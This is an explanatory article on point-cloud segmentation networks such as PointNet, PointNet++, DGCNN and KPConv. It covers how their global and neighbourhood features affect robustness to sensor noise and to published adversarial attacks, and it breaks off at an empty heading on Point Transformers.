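# Local and global features in point-cloud segmentation networks and their effect on robustness

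## Point clouds, point labels and kinds of disturbance

Point-cloud segmentation gives a label to every point in a three-dimensional scan. A laser scanner or depth camera records the positions of many thousands of points on the surfaces around it, and a segmentation program labels each one as part of, say, a wall, a car or the leg of a chair. Robots and self-driving cars use such programs to tell obstacles from open ground. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a neural network that works directly on the raw points, and most later designs build on it or react to it. PointNet labels each point using a vector computed from that point alone and a second vector, the global feature, that summarises all the points it received. Because the global feature summarises thousands of points, a few bad ones may hardly alter it, in which case it steadies the labels. But every label depends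 on the global feature, so a change to it can affect all of them.

In a scan of a chair, each point might need one of three labels: leg, seat or back. A point 45 centimetres above the floor is at about seat height on a dining chair but partway up a leg on a bar stool, so its position alone doesn't determine its label. The overall shape isn't enough either, because a summary such as "dining chair, four legs, upright back" is the same for every point, and a network that used only this summary would have to give every point the same label. With both the position and the summary, "seat" is a good guess, though not a certain one, since the back starts at about the same height.

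### What goes in and what comes out

A point cloud is a set of points, each with coordinates (x, y, z) and sometimes other values such as colour or the direction the surface faces. The set does not record which points are connected, so it does not mark where one object's surface ends and the next begins (Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran, 2026, *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation*).

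Classification gives one label to the whole cloud ("chair"). Part segmentation labels each point of a single object with a part ("leg"), and semantic segmentation labels each point of a scene with an object class ("chair", "floor", "wall"). PointNet's classifier returns one score per class. Its segmentation version returns a table of scores with a row for each point and a column for each possible label, and each point gets the label with the highest score in its row.

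A file has to list the points in some order, but the order means nothing, and n points can be listed in n! different orders. An ordinary network that reads the list as one long array performs poorly as a result. When Qi and colleagues trained such a network to classify objects, it reached 24.2% accuracy, and sorting the points first raised that only to 45.0%. No ordering of points in several dimensions is stable in general, so a slight shift of one point can move it to a quite different place in the sorted list.

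PointNet uses a shared multi-layer perceptron instead. A multi-layer perceptron is a small network that multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this over several layers. "Shared" means that the same network, with the same weights, processes every point. In one version the layers have 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 outputs, so each point's three coordinates become 1,024 numbers. Each point's result depends on that point alone, so reordering the list only reorders the results. This suits segmentation, because a point should keep its label wherever it appears in the file. To get a single vector for the whole cloud, the network also needs an operation that ignores order, such as a sum, an average or the largest value in each channel (max pooling). PointNet uses max pooling, which gave an accuracy of 87.1% on the same classification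 test.

### Datasets and scores

Two of the common datasets contain single objects. ModelNet40 is used for classification and has 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It comes from the larger ModelNet collection of 151,128 models in 660 categories, which *3D ShapeNets* (2014) describes. The ShapeNet part dataset has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, with 50 kinds of part in total. Its labels come from *A Scalable Active Framework for Region Annotation in 3D Shape Collections* (2016), in which Yi, Kim and colleagues labelled 31,963 models. For the benchmark version, they kept only the segmentations that experts had verified.

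The scene datasets are real scans. S3DIS covers 271 rooms in six areas of three buildings and has 13 classes; *Joint 2D-3D-Semantic Data for Indoor Scene Understanding* (2017) reports about 696 million coloured points. Semantic3D, described in *Semantic3D.net* (2017), has over four billion points from 30 outdoor laser scans, in eight classes. Behley, Garbade and colleagues labelled more than 43,000 lidar scans from 22 driving sequences for *SemanticKITTI* (2019). They annotated 28 classes, of which 19 remain when a network processes one scan at a time, because it cannot tell moving cars from parked ones in a single scan.

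Points sampled from a CAD model have no noise and no hidden sides, so researchers who want to test a network's robustness to damaged objects have to add the damage themselves. Real scans already contain some damage, so a network trained on them has been trained on damaged data.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of points with the right label. The usual one for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, count the points that the network labels correctly (true positives, TP), those to which it wrongly gives that label (false positives, FP) and those of the class that it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

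IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose a scan has four points, three on a leg and one on the seat. A network that labels all four "leg" has an accuracy of 75%. Its IoU is 3/4 for the leg and 0 for the seat, so its mIoU is 37.5%. Another network finds the seat point but mistakes one leg point for seat. Its accuracy is also 75%, yet its IoUs are 2/3 and 1/2, and its mIoU is about 58%. In street scans, where road and buildings supply far more points than motorcyclists do, a network can miss every motorcyclist with almost no loss of accuracy. The mIoU will show it.

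For part segmentation, Qi and colleagues compute mIoU for each shape by averaging over the parts that its category can have, and then average over shapes. A part that is absent from both the true labels and the prediction counts as 1, so a chair without armrests scores 1 for armrests if the network predicts none. PointNet's 83.7% on ShapeNet part and its 47.71% on S3DIS are therefore different measures as well as results on different tasks, and a ten-point fall in one is not equivalent to a ten-point fall in the other.

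The S3DIS result is also a rough test of the chair argument. Qi and colleagues compared PointNet with a perceptron that labelled each point from its position, its colour and three hand-made descriptions of its surroundings (point density, curvature and surface direction). This baseline reached 20.12% mIoU and 53.19% accuracy, against 47.71% and 78.62% for PointNet. PointNet also has sub-networks that align the input, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the global feature. Still, the baseline's scores show that a point's position, its colour and a few facts about its surroundings were not enough to label it reliably.

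### Two meanings of "local"

The literature uses "local feature" in two senses. In PointNet, it means a *per-point feature*, a vector that the network computes from one point alone. In PointNet++, its 2017 successor, and in most networks since, it means a *neighbourhood feature*, which the network computes from a point and those near it. Qi and colleagues are therefore right to describe PointNet's segmentation network as a combination of local and global features, and Kamal and colleagues are also right that PointNet cannot capture local structure at all. Only neighbourhood features can capture the curve of a surface or the meeting of two surfaces. Unlike per-point features, they also let a disturbance at one point affect the features of its neighbours.

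The scope of a "global" feature also depends on what the network receives at once. For ModelNet40 that is one object, usually 1,024 points. For S3DIS, Qi and colleagues cut each room into blocks of one metre by one metre and trained on 4,096 points from each block. PointNet's global feature there describes a piece of a room, perhaps the corner of a table and the floor under it, and altering a point in one block doesn't change the global feature of the next. The network still receives some information about the room, because three of the nine numbers for each point give its position relative to the whole room. For SemanticKITTI the input was a full turn of the scanner, but memory limits forced Behley and colleagues to thin each scan to 50,000 points for PointNet and PointNet++.

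### Disturbances by chance and by design

A disturbance can move points, add them, remove them or change their colour, and it can be accidental or deliberate. Scanners produce plenty of accidental disturbances. Kamal and colleagues list jitter in the measured positions, "ghost" points where there is no surface, holes where a surface is reflective or hidden, and distant objects with only a handful of points. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, a survey by Naderi and Bajić (2023), covers deliberate disturbances and sorts attacks into those that shift, add or drop points. It leaves out colour, as most of the attack literature had done.

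| What changes | By chance | By an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Points move | Sensor jitter | Small shifts that raise the network's error |
| Points appear | Ghost points | Extra points, clusters or small objects |
| Points disappear | Holes, hidden surfaces, sparse distant objects | Removal of the points that matter most to the network |
| Colour changes | Random noise in the colour channels | Colours that push points towards a wrong label |

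A *corruption* is accidental damage to the input, and some benchmarks imitate it. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make the network err. Corruptions and adversarial examples test different things even when the changes look alike. Deleting 100 points at random shows the effect of a typical random deletion, whereas an attacker deletes the 100 points they can find whose removal does the most harm. A network may do well on one test and badly on the other, and the global feature may help in one and hurt in the other.

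How harmful a disturbance an attacker can choose depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the network's structure and weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has only inputs and outputs, and grey-box attacks lie in between. *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) notes that most attacks on 3D data are white-box, although few real applications share such details with their users. Some black-box attackers can read the score for every class, but in the hard-label setting they see only the final label. Attackers can also build an adversarial example against a network they do have and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also fools the target network. White-box results are the right way to find out how badly a design can fail, but they are weaker evidence of what an attacker without inside knowledge could do to a particular car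 on the road.

### Budgets and standard attacks

An attack is meaningful only if its size is limited, because a large enough change can turn a chair into a table, which should have a different label. Naderi and Bajić describe three common measures of size for attacks that only move points. The L0 norm counts the points that changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change.

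These norms compare the clouds point by point, so they fail when the number of points differs. The usual substitutes are based on nearest neighbours. The Hausdorff distance is the largest squared distance from any point of the altered cloud to its nearest original point. The Chamfer distance adds up the nearest-point distances in both directions. A single stray point far from the object makes the Hausdorff distance large, however well the rest fits. Deleting points leaves this one-directional Hausdorff distance at zero, because every remaining point still lies on an original. For attacks that drop points, the budget is usually given as a count, such as 100 or 200.

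Most white-box attacks use gradients. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss J, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise J. The gradient of J with respect to the coordinates of each point gives the direction in which a small shift of that point raises J fastest.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It changes every coordinate by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

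change = ε · sign(gradient of J).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the cloud back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. It usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM because the best direction changes from step to step.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) turns the problem round. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damage; CW fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change that achieves it. It minimises

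D + c · g,

where D is the size of the change, c sets the balance between the two terms, and g is a penalty that stays positive until the network gives the label the attacker wants. A common choice for g is the gap between the highest score of any other label and the score of the wanted one.

PGD and CW were first designed for images with one label per input. Segmentation gives every point a label, so the attacker has to sum the loss over many points and choose which points to target. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, adapted PGD and CW to this setting under white-box access, changing coordinates, colour or both. They ran the PGD version for 50 steps and the CW version for up to 1,000, so any difference in strength between the two partly reflects the number of steps. They measured colour changes mostly by L2, because colour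 has a fixed range, and coordinate changes by L0, because the coordinate range varies between clouds.

Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In a *performance degradation* attack, the attacker tries to cause as many wrong labels as possible, whatever those labels are. In an *object hiding* attack, the attacker tries to get the points of a chosen object, say a whiteboard, labelled as wall while the rest of the room keeps its proper labels. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of hiding, so they report the share of the chosen points that took the intended label and, separately, the accuracy on all the other points, which they call *out-of-band* accuracy. A drop in out-of-band accuracy means that the attack has affected the labels of points the attacker did not alter, through the global feature or through neighbourhoods that overlap the altered object.

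## How PointNet joins a global vector to each point

PointNet attaches a copy of its global vector to every point before it assigns labels. It never compares a point with its neighbours, so one point can influence another's label only through features that the network pools over all the points. This makes it fairly easy to trace how a disturbance spreads.

### From coordinates to scores

Qi and colleagues published the following design for n points with three coordinates each and m possible labels.

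| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input points | n × 3 |
| Multiply every point by the same 3 × 3 alignment matrix | n × 3 |
| Shared perceptron with layers of 64 and 64 | n × 64 |
| Multiply every row by the same 64 × 64 alignment matrix | n × 64 (the "local" features) |
| Shared perceptron with layers of 64, 128 and 1,024 | n × 1,024 |
| Max pooling over the n rows | 1,024 (the global feature) |
| Attach the global feature to each local feature | n × 1,088 |
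| Shared perceptron with layers of 512, 256 and 128 | n × 128 |
| Final shared perceptron | n × m scores |

Max pooling takes the largest value in each channel. If a channel has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for three points, max pooling keeps 0.9 and discards the other two. Bello, Yu and Wang (2020) call this a "winner-take-all" rule in *Deep learning on 3D point clouds*. Different points can have the largest value in different channels, so the global feature usually combines values from many points. Because it has 1,024 channels, at most 1,024 points can contribute to it, and PointNet's stability theorem builds on this limit.

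The 64 local channels and 1,024 global channels add up to the 1,088 in the table. Because every point receives the same global feature, two points in the same object always get the same label if their local features are identical. The global feature can change which label goes with a given local feature from one object to another, as with the dining chair and the bar stool.

The first layer after the join does this with simple arithmetic. Write lᵢ for the local feature of point i and G for the global feature. Before its nonlinear function, the layer computes

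W₁lᵢ + W₂G + b,

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights. The term W₂G is the same for every point, so the global feature shifts each of the layer's 512 outputs by an equal amount for all n points. The nonlinear function then replaces negative values with zero. As a result, a shift can switch an output off for some points and leave it on for others, depending on their local features. One output might be positive only for points above a certain height, for instance, and the global feature would set that height.

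### Three points on a line

A miniature network of this form has three points on a line, at 0, 1.4 and 3, and computes two channels for each:

h(x) = (x, 3 − x).

The three vectors are (0, 3), (1.4, 1.6) and (3, 0). Max pooling gives (3, 3), with the first channel from the last point and the second from the first point. Suppose the network labels a point "upper" if x exceeds half of the first pooled channel, and "lower" otherwise. The threshold is then 1.5, so the points at 0 and 1.4 are "lower" and the point at 3 is "upper".

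If the last point moves from 3 to 2.7, the pooled vector becomes (2.7, 3) and the threshold falls to 1.35. The point at 1.4 then becomes "upper", although it hasn't moved.

A disturbance can change a label here through two paths. On the *direct path*, a point's own feature affects only that point's label. On the *shared path*, a point changes the global vector, which affects every label. Other changes to the same three points act through one path, the other, or neither.

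| Change | Pooled vector | Threshold | Labels of the three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 1.5 | lower, lower, upper |
| Last point moves from 3 to 2.7 | (2.7, 3) | 1.35 | lower, **upper**, upper |
| Middle point moves from 1.4 to 1.6 | (3, 3) | 1.5 | lower, **upper**, upper |
| First point moves from 0 to 0.3 | (3, 2.7) | 1.5 | lower, lower, upper |
| A stray point appears at 7 | (7, 3) | 3.5 | lower, lower, **lower** |

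When the middle point moves to 1.6, its label changes only through the direct path, because the point does not supply the maximum in either channel. When the first point moves, the global vector changes but no label does, because the labelling rule does not use the second channel. The stray point does the most damage per point because it lies far outside the original range, so it sets the maximum in the first channel and moves the threshold past all the other points.

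Whether a label flips also depends on how close the point is to the threshold. The middle point starts only 0.1 below it, and its label flips once the last point has moved below 2.8. If the middle point had been at 0.5, moving the last point to 2.7 would have changed the global vector just as much but flipped no labels. A real network has 1,024 pooled channels and several layers after the join, but the same reasoning holds. A disturbance can affect other points through the global vector only if it changes that vector, and even then it flips a point's label only if another label's score was close enough to overtake it.

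### The alignment networks

A point's label should stay the same when the whole object rotates, so PointNet's two alignment matrices are meant to bring every object into a standard pose before feature extraction. The 3 × 3 matrix can rotate, stretch or shear the cloud, and the 64 × 64 matrix does the equivalent for the 64 channels. Both matrices depend on the whole input cloud, because a small PointNet computes each one using a shared perceptron with layers of 64, 128 and 1,024 channels, max pooling over all the points, and two further layers of 512 and 256 units.

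PointNet's "local" feature for each point also depends on the other points, unless the alignment networks are removed. If a disturbed point changes an alignment matrix, it changes the local features of all n points. The alignment matrices are therefore a second path, besides the global vector, through which one point can affect the others, and they act earlier in the network.

The larger matrix was hard to train. Qi and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss,

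‖I − AAᵀ‖²,

where A is the 64 × 64 matrix, I is the identity matrix and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. The penalty pushes A towards an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves lengths and angles and so loses no information. On ModelNet40, the classifier reached 87.1% with no alignment, 87.9% with the 3 × 3 matrix and 86.9% with the 64 × 64 matrix alone. The penalty raised that last figure to 87.4%, and both matrices with the penalty reached 89.2%. Alignment therefore gained about two points of accuracy on clean objects, in exchange for an extra route by which points can affect one another.

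Unlike the published design, the code that Qi and colleagues released for labelling scenes has no alignment networks. It also shrinks the pooled vector from 1,024 channels to 128 and attaches it to each point's 1,024-channel vector, for a total of 1,152. The global part makes up a ninth of this joined vector, compared with sixteen-seventeenths in the published design. A count of channels doesn't measure influence, because training can give a few channels large weights. *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Point Cloud Segmentation* (2020) uses the published version, with alignment networks and 1,088 joined channels. Two experiments on "PointNet" may therefore have tested networks with different shared paths.

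### Why max pooling

Qi and colleagues compared several ways to combine the points on ModelNet40, using the same shared perceptron and no alignment networks. Max pooling reached 87.1% accuracy, average pooling 83.8%, and an attention sum 83.0%. The attention sum computes a score for each point, normalizes the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to sum the point features. A recurrent network, which reads the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Widening the pooled vector from 64 to 1,024 channels added two to four percentage points.

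Max pooling probably performs best because one distinctive point can set a channel at full strength. If only a few points lie on the spout of a teapot, averaging over a thousand points nearly erases their contribution. But max pooling can also be more sensitive when a point is disturbed. Moving one of 1,024 points so that its value in some channel falls by 0.3 lowers the average by about 0.0003. Under max pooling, the same move has no effect if another point holds the maximum, but it can lower the pooled value by the full 0.3 if the moved point held the maximum and no other point had a value close to it.

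This comparison measured classification, and its result may not carry over to segmentation. In *LPMNet*, Öngün and Temizel (2020) built a PointNet-style network that reconstructs objects and labels their parts. It labelled 93.84% of test points correctly with a PointNet feature extractor and practically the same share, 93.61%, when mean pooling replaced max pooling. The reconstructions became clearly worse, which they attribute to the average producing a smoothed, typical shape. A rough idea of the shape may be enough to tell a leg from a seat. However, their networks handled only one category of object at a time, so the pooled vector didn't need to encode whether the object was a chair or a lamp.

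### How much the global vector adds

On S3DIS, PointNet reaches 47.71% mIoU and the baseline with hand-made features reaches 20.12%. Qi and colleagues call the baseline's classifier a standard perceptron but don't give its size, so part of the gap may come from PointNet having larger or better-trained layers, and not only from the global vector and alignment.

Alignment is a less plausible explanation because PointNet may have matched its published S3DIS score without it. *Exploring Spatial Context for 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (Engelmann, Kontogianni and colleagues, 2018) reproduced that score with the reference implementation, getting 47.6%. If that run used the released scene code unchanged, the network had no alignment matrices.

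The baseline also had an advantage, since its handcrafted features describe a point's surroundings and PointNet's per-point features do not. PointNet and the baseline differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the gain comes from the global vector.

Öngün and Temizel removed the global vector from their part-labelling network and left the rest unchanged. The network has no alignment matrices because the objects already share a pose. Test accuracy fell from 93.51% to 86.95%, so the share of wrong labels doubled. Accuracy on the training objects also fell, from 96.23% to 87.47%. This suggests that the per-point features lacked information that the labels required, because a network that only generalised badly would still have done well on the objects it had trained on.

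The 87% that remained shows that position alone can determine most labels when every object belongs to one category and faces the same way. The global vector should help more where position is less predictive of the label, as in a cluttered room, but this experiment can't confirm that.

Later networks give similar results, with smaller or less exact differences. Removing global average pooling from *SFPNet* (2024), a network for laser scans that already combines information over several distances, lowered its mIoU on the nuScenes driving dataset from 80.1% to 78.1%. In *P3-SAM* (2025), a network that divides objects into parts, a segmentation stage with a global feature did better than one without. Neither network works like PointNet internally, so these results support the general value of a global summary but provide little evidence about PointNet's particular version.

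Qi and colleagues also tested whether the join gives each point useful information. They changed the last layer to predict the surface normal at each point, which is the direction the surface faces there. A single point's coordinates don't determine its normal, because a surface of any slope can pass through a given position. The network still produced reasonable normals, smoother than the reference ones. Information about the rest of the object must therefore have reached each point by one of the shared paths.

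The global vector may only identify the overall shape, which could be enough to predict a point's normal when combined with the point's position. For example, a point at the top of a table has a normal that points up. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the vector stores the fine geometry around every point, but the evidence is only pictures, without measurements of error, and can't show which explanation is right.

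### Results on object parts

For the ShapeNet part dataset, Qi and colleagues enlarged the network. It joins a global vector of 2,048 channels to each point's features from five layers, which have 64, 128, 128, 128 and 512 channels. It also adds 16 numbers that encode the object's category, with a 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other fifteen. The joined vector has 3,024 channels per point.

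PointNet scored 83.7% mIoU. The earlier method of Yi and colleagues, which used hand-designed geometric features and correspondences between shapes, scored 81.4%, and a network that divided space into a grid of small cubes scored 79.4%. PointNet's scores by category ranged from 95.3% for laptops to 57.9% for rockets, which had only 66 shapes.

Because the researchers supply the category, the network doesn't have to work out from the points whether the object is a mug or a motorbike. Disturbing the points can't change this part of the global information. A damaged chair may lose part of its pooled vector, but the input still includes its category. *Global Attention-Guided Dual-Domain Point Cloud Feature Learning for Classification and Segmentation* (2024) still supplies the category in the same way. Robustness scores from this dataset may therefore overstate the robustness of a network that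 would have to recognise the object unaided in use.

The most common errors occurred at the boundaries between parts, such as where a table leg meets the top. PointNet also tended to label small parts as larger ones nearby, for example labelling some jet engines as wing or fuselage. One would expect both errors from a network without neighbourhood features, since a boundary shows up mainly as a change in the surface from one point to the next. Like the middle point in the three-point example, boundary points probably have close scores for competing labels, so a small change in the global vector would flip their labels first.

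### One global vector per block

On S3DIS, PointNet's global vector summarises only a one-metre block of a room. Engelmann and colleagues explain that the blocks extend from floor to ceiling, so one might contain some floor, half a desk, a stretch of wall and a piece of ceiling. They call the pooled vector a block-feature. The vector can encode a flat surface at desk height within the block, but not a whiteboard two metres away.

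Engelmann and colleagues tested how much this limits accuracy by processing four neighbouring blocks together and using a recurrent unit to exchange information between their pooled vectors. The mIoU rose from 47.6% to 49.7%. Chairs improved from 42.0% to 47.4% and tables from 54.1% to 58.1%. Sofas fell from 9.6% to 6.9%, although they are usually wider than a block and should have benefited. The sofa result is not very reliable because the dataset contains only 55 sofas.

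In a second set of experiments, with blocks at random positions, PointNet scored 43.5%. Widening the view by adding blocks of other sizes around the same spot raised the score to 44.4%. Keeping the single one-metre block but pooling and joining a second time helped more, raising it to 45.9%. Combining the wider view with two extra rounds of pooling gave 47.8%.

The choice of test rooms affects these numbers as much as some of the design changes do. The 47.71% comes from six rounds of training and testing, with a different area of the buildings held out each time. *Know What Your Neighbors Do* (Engelmann, Kontogianni and colleagues, 2018) reports 41.09% for PointNet on Area 5 alone. Neither score is still competitive, and HyperAI's *Semantic Segmentation On S3DIS* lists several later networks above 73%.

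Splitting point clouds into blocks remained common after other networks had outperformed PointNet. *RandLA-Net* (2020) notes that almost all earlier networks handled only about 4,000 points or one-metre blocks at a time. The typical training set-up in *S3DIS for 3D Semantic Segmentation*, part of the documentation for the MMDetection3D software toolkit, still uses one-metre blocks of 4,096 points.

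PointNet processes each block separately, so a disturbance in one block can affect another only through the room-relative positions in the input, which are scaled from 0 to 1. If the software measures the room from the disturbed scan, a single stray point beyond the walls stretches that scale and shifts the inputs of every block.

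## How later networks build from neighbourhoods to whole scenes

PointNet goes from single points to a whole object or block in one step. PointNet++, which Qi and colleagues published in 2017, adds intermediate stages by summarising small neighbourhoods, grouping those summaries into larger neighbourhoods, and repeating the process. In their pictures of labelled rooms, PointNet got the overall layout right but missed the furniture, while PointNet++ found much more of it. Most later segmentation networks also combine several scales, but they differ in how they define a neighbourhood and whether they still compute a single vector for the whole input.

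These choices also determine how a disturbance spreads. In PointNet, it can reach other points only through the alignment matrices and the global vector. A network that works with neighbourhoods gives it many more routes, most of them short.

### One level of PointNet++

PointNet++ repeats a unit called *set abstraction*, which selects some points as centres, gathers the points around each centre, and turns each group into one vector. The output is a smaller point cloud with a longer vector at each point, so the unit can run again on it.

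The centres come from *farthest point sampling*. The algorithm starts at some point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from its nearest existing centre. For example, if the points lie at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 on a line and the network needs three centres, the algorithm might start at 0, then add 6 and 2. With a stray point at 20, it would add 20 and then 6, so 2 would no longer be a centre. A stray point far from everything else is almost certain to become a centre, and it can change which other points become centres, even distant ones.

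On clean objects, the choice of centres matters little. Qi and colleagues ran their ModelNet40 classifier ten times with different random seeds, which changed the starting point for choosing centres. The global features varied by about 2% and the accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. The test didn't add or move any points, so it didn't measure the effect of stray points.

PointNet++ gathers the neighbours of a centre with a *ball query*, which takes all points within a fixed radius, up to a maximum number. Taking the k nearest points instead would make the region larger where the scan is sparse, so a feature vector might describe two centimetres of surface in one place and twenty in another. On evenly sampled objects, the two methods performed about equally well, with 90.7% accuracy for a radius of 0.2 and 90.3% for the 64 nearest points. Moving a point can carry it across the boundary of a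 ball, and adding a point to a full ball can displace another.

A small PointNet then processes each group. It first subtracts the centre's coordinates from those of every point in the group. For a centre c and neighbours xⱼ with features fⱼ, it computes

g = max over j of h(xⱼ − c, fⱼ),

where h is a shared perceptron and the maximum is separate for each channel. Because the coordinates are relative, the network can recognise the same corner or edge anywhere in the scan. But the centre is itself a point of the cloud. If it moves by one centimetre, the relative coordinates of all its neighbours change by one centimetre, although none of them has moved. Max pooling then works as it does in PointNet, on a smaller scale: a change gets through only if it alters the largest value in some channel.

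The balls overlap, so a single point usually contributes to several of them. *PointGL* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2024) calculates that if a level reduces N points to M centres with K neighbours each, a point belongs to KM/N groups on average. Typically M is half of N and K is between 16 and 64, which gives 8 to 32 groups. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid the repeated computation, but KM/N is also the average number of centres that one disturbed point can reach in a single level.

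### From small balls to the whole object, or nearly

For part segmentation, PointNet++ uses 512 centres with a radius of 0.2, then 128 centres with a radius of 0.4. A final set abstraction layer pools the features at all 128 centres into one vector of 1,024 numbers. This is a global feature like PointNet's, except that the network pools it from neighbourhood features.

Whether PointNet++ has a global feature depends on the task. The version for scenes has four levels, with 1,024, 256, 64 and 16 centres. It doesn't compute a single vector for the whole scene, or for the 1.5 by 1.5 by 3 metre box that it processes at one time.

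The radii in the scene version are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.5. Each of the 16 final vectors can depend only on points within 1.5 of its centre, except that more distant points can influence which centres are chosen. If the radii are in metres, as the box's dimensions are, a point on the floor can't directly affect a final vector centred on the ceiling.

Real scans are dense near the scanner and sparse far away, and a small ball in a sparse region may contain too few points to show any pattern. Qi and colleagues offer two remedies. *Multi-scale grouping* draws balls of several radii around each centre, runs a separate small PointNet on each, and joins the results. During training they also delete points at random, at a rate drawn for each cloud between 0 and 95%, so the network has to learn which radius to rely on at which density. *Multi-resolution grouping* joins a region's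 usual summary, computed from the level below, to a vector that one PointNet computes directly from all the raw points in the region. It is much faster, taking 87 milliseconds for a batch of eight objects against 163 for multi-scale grouping. It also means that a disturbed point can affect a large region without first altering the summary of a small one.

### Carrying the features back

After several levels only a few centres have features, but segmentation needs a label for every point. PointNet++ reverses the thinning one level at a time, in a process called *feature propagation*. For a point x it takes the three nearest centres of the coarser level and averages their features, with more weight for closer centres:

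f(x) = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃), with wᵢ = 1 / d(x, xᵢ)².

Suppose the three centres are 1, 2 and 2 centimetres away and have the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 in some channel. The weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/4, and the point receives (0.9 + 0.075 + 0.15) / 1.5 = 0.75. If a disturbance lowers the nearest centre's value by 0.6, the point's value falls by 0.4. If the centre with the value 0.6 drops to zero instead, the point's value falls by only 0.1. Interpolation can therefore spread a disturbance to points that were in none of the balls it affected during grouping.

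Averaging blurs detail because two points on either side of the edge between a table top and its leg have almost the same three centres at almost the same distances, so they receive almost the same vector. *Skip connections* restore this detail by joining the averaged vector at each level to the one the point already had at that level on the way up. A shared perceptron then merges the two. The coarse vector might indicate a table, and the fine one a vertical surface.

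In the part-segmentation version of PointNet++, the coarsest level has only one vector, the global feature, so the averaging used in propagation copies it unchanged to all 128 centres. Skip connections then join it to each centre's own features, much as PointNet joins global and local features, and two more propagation steps carry the result down to the individual points. PointNet++ scored 85.1% mIoU on ShapeNet part, against 83.7% for PointNet, but it also received surface normals as input, so the hierarchy may not account for the whole improvement.

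For whole rooms, Qi and colleagues label the points in one box at a time and use a majority vote when boxes disagree about a point's label. If boxes overlap, a disturbed point can affect the votes of every box that contains it.

### Neighbours in feature space

PointNet++ selects each point's neighbours only by distance in space. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, a network without that restriction. DGCNN first computes new features from each point's nearest neighbours in space, 20 in the standard classifier, and then selects neighbours again by the distance between feature vectors. Two legs of a table can be a metre apart and still have similar features, so they can be neighbours in later layers.

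Each layer, called EdgeConv, computes

xᵢ′ = max over neighbours j of h(xᵢ, xⱼ − xᵢ).

The difference xⱼ − xᵢ describes the patch around the point, and xᵢ gives the patch's location. The network classified 91.7% of ModelNet40 objects correctly with a fixed set of neighbours. Using differences instead of the neighbours' raw vectors raised this to 92.2%. Searching for neighbours again at every layer, the most distinctive part of the design, added another 0.7 points, for 92.9%.

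When a network chooses neighbours by feature similarity, a disturbance can spread across the object. If a point's feature vector changes, the point can become a neighbour of points on the far side, or stop being one. Each point has a fixed number of neighbours, but it can be a neighbour of any number of other points. Wang and colleagues say the receptive field is as wide as the whole cloud.

DGCNN keeps all its points throughout, so it does not need sampling or interpolation. Like PointNet, it combines global and per-point features. After the EdgeConv layers, it max-pools over all points and attaches the resulting global vector to each point's features from every layer. Its part-segmentation version also begins with an alignment matrix computed from the input cloud. On S3DIS, it used the same one-metre blocks as PointNet, so its global vector there also describes a single block. It reached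 56.1% mIoU, against PointNet's 47.6%.

ResGCN-28, from 2019, stacks 28 graph layers of this kind. Very deep stacks are hard to train, so it uses *residual connections*, which add each layer's input to its output so that the layer only has to learn a correction. It also chooses each point's neighbours from a longer list of the nearest points in feature space, keeping, for example, every third one, so that 16 neighbours cover a wider range. Although 28 layers can already spread information widely, ResGCN-28 ends by max-pooling over all points and attaching the resulting global vector to each of them.

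### Random sampling and kernel points

RandLA-Net dropped the global vector. It was designed to label large scans in one pass, and farthest point sampling is slow on a million points, so it keeps a random quarter of the points at each level. Random sampling may discard the only points on a thin pole. To limit this loss, each level combines every point's features with those of its 16 nearest neighbours in space, twice, before sampling. A surviving point can then contain information from up to 256 (16 × 16) points. RandLA-Net combines neighbours by a weighted sum with learned weights, whereas PointNet++ takes a maximum. During upsampling, each point copies the features of the nearest surviving point, and skip connections restore detail.

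The random draw ignores positions, so moving a point doesn't affect which other points survive. With farthest point sampling it can.

KPConv, also from 2019, is closer to an image filter. An image filter has separate weights for each cell of a small grid, but the neighbours of a 3D point don't sit on a grid. KPConv instead places *kernel points*, typically 15, in a ball around each centre, and gives each one its own weight matrix. It multiplies a neighbour's features by the matrices of the kernel points close to it, and each kernel point's influence falls linearly with distance. If the influence reaches zero at 10 centimetres, a neighbour 4 centimetres from a kernel point counts at 0.6, and moving it to 6 centimetres reduces that to 0.4. KPConv then sums the contributions, so even a small movement changes the result a little, whereas the output of max pooling might not change.

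Li and colleagues mention KPConv for its deformable kernels. The network uses nearby features to compute how to shift the kernel points to suit the local shape, so changing one neighbour can alter how the filter treats the others. KPConv also thins the cloud with a grid and keeps one representative per cell, so moving a point changes only the representatives of the cells it leaves and enters. The segmentation version of KPConv has no global vector.

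### The Point Transformers

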